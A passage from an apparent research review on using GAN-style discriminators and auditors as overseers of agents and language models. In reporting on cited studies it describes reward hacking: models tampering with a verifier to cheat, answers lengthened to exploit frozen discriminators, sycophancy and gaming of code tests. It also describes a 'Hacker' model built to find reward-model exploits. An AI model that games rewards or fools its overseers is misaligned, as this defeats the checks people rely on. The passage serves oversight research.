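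Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the generator's gradient under the original loss vanishes as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. They also trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the images looked very good.

This result changes how we should interpret a discriminator that seems to be guessing. During training, the discriminator is always somewhat out of date, so it is easier to fool than the best possible one. An overseer with 50% accuracy may therefore be facing a perfect imitator, or it may just be out of date. Training a new overseer against the frozen system would help distinguish these cases, though it could not rule out the generators that Chen and colleagues constructed.

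### Stabilizing the game

Wasserstein GANs address the missing gradient by replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability, and is trained to widen the difference between the average scores of real and generated samples. A limit on how steeply the score can change keeps it from jumping at a sharp boundary and staying flat on either side. For the two parallel lines that Fedus and colleagues tested, the Wasserstein distance is the gap between the lines, so it shrinks as the generated line moves toward the real one.

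Wasserstein GANs can still cycle. The xy game is the Wasserstein version of the small GAN that Mescheder and colleagues studied, and they showed that Wasserstein GANs do not always converge when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. The problem of a small discriminator also remains, because a network of limited size can only approximate the true Wasserstein distance.

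Gradient penalties do address the cycling. They lower the discriminator's objective when its output changes steeply near a sample, so that the discriminator flattens out as the generator reaches the data. In the xy game the discriminator's slope is y, and subtracting y²/2 from its objective changes its update to y + η(x − y). The table compares the methods with η = 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

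| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | grows from 1 to 1.64 |
| Alternating | stays between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, with gradient penalty | falls from 1 to 0.008 |

Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind make more general GANs converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. An earlier penalty for Wasserstein GANs drives the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator even after the generator has reached the data.

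Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, extended the convergence proof to a newer loss. Penalizing the slope only at real samples satisfies the theorem's conditions, but in practice training diverged quickly. It became stable when they also penalized the slope at generated samples. They explain that early training is probably too far from the equilibrium for the theorem to apply.

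With both penalties, Huang and colleagues could remove most of the tricks that earlier GANs relied on. On a standard dataset of faces, their model scored 2.75 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They did not test it on large text-to-image tasks. Instability is therefore a much weaker objection to image GANs than it was in 2017. The remedy does not carry over directly to language models, because a slope describes the effect of tiny changes to a sample, and text cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

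### Mode collapse

Mode collapse happens because the generator switches to whatever the discriminator currently accepts, before the discriminator has adjusted. In the earlier example with two equally common outcomes, A and B, suppose the generator produces only B. The optimal discriminator then outputs 1 on A and 1/3 on B. Against that discriminator, the generator does best by producing only A. Once the discriminator adjusts, the two values swap and the generator returns to B. If each player responds fully to the other, this cycle never ends. The generator produces A and B equally often over time, but only one of them at any moment.

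The outcome depends on the order of moves. In the 2014 theorem, the generator is optimized against the best discriminator for whatever distribution it produces, whereas in training it is optimized only against the current discriminator. Christiano's proposal to train the discriminator against all the generator's past strategies would slow the cycle in which each network adapts to the other. But the latest generator could still produce only one outcome, and recovering the variety would require choosing among its past versions at random.

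Even when training is stable, the variety of the generator's samples also depends on the loss. Huang and colleagues explain that the classic loss rewards the generator for moving every sample just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if all the samples end up in the same place. Their loss instead scores each generated sample relative to a real one, which in effect maintains a boundary around every real sample. They compared the two on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With both gradient penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the generator produced only 693 of the kinds with the classic loss and all 1,000 with theirs.

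*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that a generator can produce every kind of example and still lose the variety within each kind. On a set of small photographs, the model by Huang and colleagues scored 0.59 on recall, which measures how much of the real variety a generator covers. Many diffusion models, the main rival method, scored about 0.63. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training. In one setting in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), an image generator trained with a GAN loss alone gave the same output for different prompts.

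A missing behaviour can be both important and rare, which is a problem for an overseer. Suppose a human refuses 2% of requests, and an imitator behaves identically except that it never refuses. If the discriminator sees only whether a response is a refusal, the JSD between the two is about 0.007 nats, or 1% of its maximum, so an imitator that cannot refuse would look almost perfect by this measure. A refusal proves that the human answered, but any other response is almost uninformative, and the optimal discriminator outputs 0.495 on it. It does best by guessing "human" after a refusal and "imitator" otherwise, which is right only 51% of the time.

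Judging responses in batches makes the gap easier to detect. In 100 responses, the human will refuse at least once with probability 87%, so a discriminator that sees 100 responses from the same source can identify that source about 93% of the time. Seeing the requests also helps, because if the human always refuses the same recognizable 2% of requests, compliance with one of them proves that the imitator answered. Overall accuracy is still 51%, but the training signal is strong on the requests where the imitator is wrong. This works only if the discriminator has learned to recognize those rare requests.

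Retrodiction handles this case much better. It scores an imitator by the probability it assigned to the human's actual answer, so an imitator that assigns zero probability to refusal gets an infinitely bad score the first time the human refuses.

Collapse therefore does most harm when the aim is imitation, because the case for imitating a careful human rests partly on things the human seldom does, such as refusing, asking for help or stopping. It matters less when one good answer is enough. For example, a user who needs a proof of a theorem loses nothing if the system always gives the same correct one. But collapse also makes an overseer's errors more harmful on such tasks, because if the overseer gives its highest score to a flawed answer, a collapsed generator will produce that answer every time.

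## Experiments: learned discriminators as overseers of agents and language models

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used a discriminator to oversee an agent's training. Their generator is a policy, a network that chooses an action in each situation. The discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's pairs of situations and actions from the policy's. Its output is the policy's only reward, so the policy learns the task without using the task's real score.

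Ho and Ermon tried this on nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body run. The experts were policies they had trained on the real scores. On the harder problems, their method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with the fewest demonstrations. On the humanoid it equalled the expert every time, while behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly to predict the expert's actions, never got above 60%. Their method needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning, but the policy needs many attempts in the simulator.

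In the same year, Christiano worked with Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine on *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what reward they were pursuing, or what cost they were avoiding. One standard version assumes that the demonstrator produces a behaviour τ with probability p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is the unknown cost and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finn and her co-authors assumed that we can also calculate q(τ), the generator's probability of producing τ. They then built the discriminator from the 2014 formula:

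D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

Since q is known, training can change D only by changing c and Z. They proved that the usual discriminator loss then fits c just as inverse reinforcement learning would. The generator's reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals −c(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z. The first term favours low-cost behaviour, and the second favours variety because it is large for behaviours the generator rarely produces.

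At equilibrium this discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as any discriminator does, but the learned cost c remains and could be used to train another agent. The language-model studies below use ordinary discriminators, whose scores reflect only how the demonstrations differ from the model's current outputs.

### Discriminators that reward language models

Unlike the original GAN method, reinforcement learning can train a text generator, because it needs only a score for each whole response. In three recent studies, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the responses that score above their average more likely.

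Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They could collect its answers but not see its internal probabilities. The real data are GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from chatbot users. The discriminator starts as a copy of the small model, takes the prompt and the whole answer as input, and learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the small model's.

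On held-out prompts, GPT-4o gave the largest adversarially trained model a score of 52.1, compared with 50.0 before training and 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, scored 51.7. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained models in most comparisons. But a model that imitated GPT-5-Chat perfectly would not outscore it. The model's answers averaged 439 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 329 for GPT-5-Chat, so training against the discriminator left an obvious difference in length, which may have raised the model's score.

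In a toy test by Chi and colleagues with ten possible outputs, a student trained with the adversarial method concentrated its answers on the outputs it could easily reproduce, while a fine-tuned student spread its answers over all ten. They regard this concentration as an advantage for copying a stronger model, but it would be a fault if the neglected outputs were a careful human's refusals. They did not measure how varied the language models' answers were.

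Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a much simpler discriminator whose weights anyone can read. Their demonstrations come from AI models, not from humans as the title suggests. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The discriminator takes only eight numbers per answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. It computes a weighted sum of 44 terms (these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products) and converts it into a probability.

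The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on the demonstrations, then trained it against the discriminator. Excluding ties, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the result over the original model in 85.8% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. Training the fine-tuned model to maximize the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead gave 73.8%. With a different model, Gemma 3, maximizing the ratings did better than training against the discriminator, at 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

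Closer imitation does not explain the gain to 85.8%. During that training, the measured distance between the model's eight numbers and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, yet the discriminator could still barely tell the two apart. This can happen because, as Wiliński and colleagues show, their discriminator can do no better than guess whenever the averages of all 44 terms agree, even if the answers differ in other ways. They did not separately measure how varied the answers were.

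*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a verifier, which decides whether a response succeeds at the task. The reward is 0 if the response fails, and otherwise it is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response came from the demonstrations. For two of the three tasks, people wrote the demonstrations, which are 22,000 repairs to faulty programs and 25,000 stories from Reddit.

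For program repair, the discriminator is given the problem, the faulty program and the repaired one, without the model's reasoning. Training with both the discriminator and the verifier raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the verifier alone, and kept the changes about as small as human ones. With the verifier alone, the model rewrote programs from scratch despite being prompted not to. With the discriminator alone, it made small changes but became no more accurate. The model learned from the discriminator only how human repairs look, as with the grammar-only discriminator that MIRI's researchers had warned about, and it needed the verifier to learn to make repairs that work.

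For stories, the "verifier" is another language model, which compares each story with a human one. The share of stories that beat a human one rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone scored slightly higher, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre and pacing. The discriminator kept the stories more varied and closer to the human mix. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that a discriminator can reduce collapse, though only on the features the researchers measured.

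The discriminator here reads a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full text instead, it relied on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training.

### Freezing the discriminator

Reward hacking appeared quickly when the discriminator stopped learning. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator against a fixed copy of their model, then froze the discriminator and trained the model on its scores. After about 300 steps, the model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable when the discriminator kept learning.

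The readable weights in the study by Wiliński and colleagues show how this happens. Their initial discriminator scored longer answers higher. When they froze it, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminator rated the model's answer above a demonstration in about 92% of pairs. When they kept updating the discriminator, answers averaged 648 tokens, and the judge preferred them to those of the model trained with the frozen one in 84% of decided comparisons. But a frozen discriminator worked almost as well once they removed length from its eight numbers. Updating helped most where the designers had left in a feature that the model could exploit.

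To test hacking, Damani and colleagues gave a model an arithmetic task and let it tamper with the verifier. Without a discriminator, the model cheated in over 96% of its answers, even with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. With a discriminator, it cheated in 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around step 30 and then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator treated it as a sign of a machine-made answer.

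The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them also involved cheating. If half of the model's passing answers cheat, an optimal discriminator scores those answers 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and the honest ones 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. At a cheating rate of 10%, both score 0.5 and the discriminator no longer discourages cheating. At 1%, the cheating answers score 0.91 and the honest ones 0.48, so the discriminator would encourage cheating. The final rate was lower than perfect imitation would give, so matching the demonstrations cannot fully explain it, and a designer could not count on it elsewhere. If most of the demonstrations had involved cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded it.

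### How strong should the discriminator be?

Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the model. An overly strong discriminator can stall reinforcement learning, just as it can stall an image GAN. If the discriminator gives all eight responses to a prompt a probability near zero, none scores much above the average, and the model learns almost nothing.

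Chi and colleagues found that a larger discriminator did not help either. Replacing a discriminator of 3 billion parameters with one of 7 billion lowered the small model's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up also reduced a larger model's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

The discriminator has to be held back only because it judges where a response came from, so this counts less than it seems to against the suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that a reward agent should be more powerful than the system it checks. If anything reveals that a machine wrote a repair, a perfect judge of origin gives it zero, even if the repair is flawless. Strengthening a judge of correctness does no such harm, provided the model sometimes succeeds, because even a perfect one gives full marks to any repair that works. Damani and colleagues could use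 a restrained discriminator because a separate program ran the tests. Their design doesn't show where a stronger judge would come from without such a program.

The verifier does not give correctness absolute priority, either. With an optimal discriminator, the average reward is

pass rate × (1/2 − Δ/4)

where Δ measures how far the passing responses are from the demonstrations, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. A model that passes 60% of the time with Δ = 0 earns 0.30. So does one that passes 80% of the time with Δ = 0.5. Training would be indifferent between them, although the second is right much more often. No large sacrifice of this kind appeared on program repair, where accuracy stayed close to that of the verifier alone.

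*Right in the Right Way* uses other measures to stabilize training. It draws half of each batch of model responses for the discriminator from recent responses and half at random from all the passing responses so far. This is close to Christiano's 2015 proposal to train Eva against all of Arthur's past strategies. The discriminator also trains alone for 20 steps before the model starts to learn. Damani and colleagues write that such engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

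Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability. Their discriminator is simple enough to refit almost exactly at each update, which isn't guaranteed with a large network. This brings training closer to what the 2014 proof assumed. The drawback is that the discriminator can use only eight properties of an answer.

### An auditor inside the reward model

In a game about quality, the overseer can use a model's internal activations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds such a game around a frozen reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. A "Hacker" language model searches for responses that get undeservedly high rewards. A small "Auditor" network takes the reward model's activations as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good.

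The genuine examples are responses that people preferred and that the researchers also checked with a measure specific to each task. To label exploits automatically, the researchers compute a suspicion score from two quantities, excess and alignment. The excess is how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. The alignment is how well the Hacker's response lines up, in the reward model's activations, with the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. The score is the excess multiplied by one minus the alignment. For example, if the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, the excess is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. The suspicion score is then (1 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.8 if the alignment is 0.1, and 0.2 if the alignment is 0.9.

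A new model is then trained with each reward multiplied by the square or cube of the Auditor's probability. With the square, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average summary length | Gaming of code tests |
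|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced these faults without making the model less useful. With the Auditor, the model solved 38.4% of programming problems, slightly more than the 37.1% it solved with the ordinary reward model. Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's responses helped less, which suggests that the Auditor's benefit does not come only from extra data.

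Beigi and colleagues also compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. This supports the idea that internal information helps an overseer, but the comparison is uneven because the Auditor had trained on exploits and GPT-4 had only a prompt.

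The activations also belong to the reward model, whereas informed oversight concerns what the *agent* knows. If the agent plagiarized a book that the reward model had never encountered, the activations would probably show no trace of it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the method may miss failures that align with the preferred direction or come from mistakes in the preference data.

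They also had to balance the players. After a warm-up period, the Auditor updates only while its average rating of the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading it. They then freeze the Auditor while training the final model, arguing that it has already faced a more determined opponent. That worked in their tests, but it relies on the Hacker having found the same kinds of exploit as the final model will. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length was only slightly better than chance at detecting when a model had gamed code tests.

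### Other judges, other labels

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a generator to corrupt correct steps in mathematical solutions and a reward model to detect the errors. This is close to the proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because one model searches for the other's mistakes. A program labels each altered step as correct or incorrect by comparing its numbers, order of operations and text with a reference solution. The generator's reward is 1 for an error that the reward model accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct.

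The reward model, with 8 billion parameters, then guided other models as they solved problems. On average, their accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best earlier reward model that the researchers tested. It even helped a solver with 120 billion parameters, which suggests that an overseer can be useful to a much larger model, although that solver was not being trained to fool it. The reward model also repeatedly missed errors in which a solver applied a theorem without checking that its conditions held. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had difficulty inventing such errors, in which case the reward model would have had few examples to learn from.

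In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model rewrites requests, a defender model answers them, and a third, larger model judges the answers. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. The attacker earns rewards when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were just the opposite of the defender's, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

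For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 31.6% to 4.7%. Llama 3.1 also became safer, but its compliance with harmless requests on one test fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues then varied the design for Qwen, and the quality of the judge mattered more than having an attacker that improved. With an attacker that did not improve, the success rate was 5.1% on the same set and 16.6% instead of 8.5% on a second set. When the judge scored answers one at a time rather than comparing two side by side, the rates rose to 14.1% and 30.8%.

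### Tasks that nobody can check

All six language-model studies relied on answers or judgments that the researchers already had. They used unit tests to check programs, reference solutions to label mathematical errors, and capable models to supply demonstrations or judge results. The experiments therefore test whether an overseer can learn and enforce an existing standard, not whether competition between models can create one for work that no available judge can evaluate.

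A faulty output would count as a success if neither the overseer nor the final evaluation could detect the fault. For example, a model could copy an obscure story instead of writing one. The discriminator in the story experiment sees only a description of the plot, style and tone, and the judge has no record of where the text came from, so a high score would not show that the story was original.

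To test this, researchers would need tasks that they can check but the overseer cannot, and would have to keep the answers out of training. The arithmetic experiment comes closest, because the researchers trained the model with a flawed test and kept a sound one for themselves. But o4-mini could already solve the problems, and its mostly honest demonstrations showed the discriminator what an honest answer looked like.
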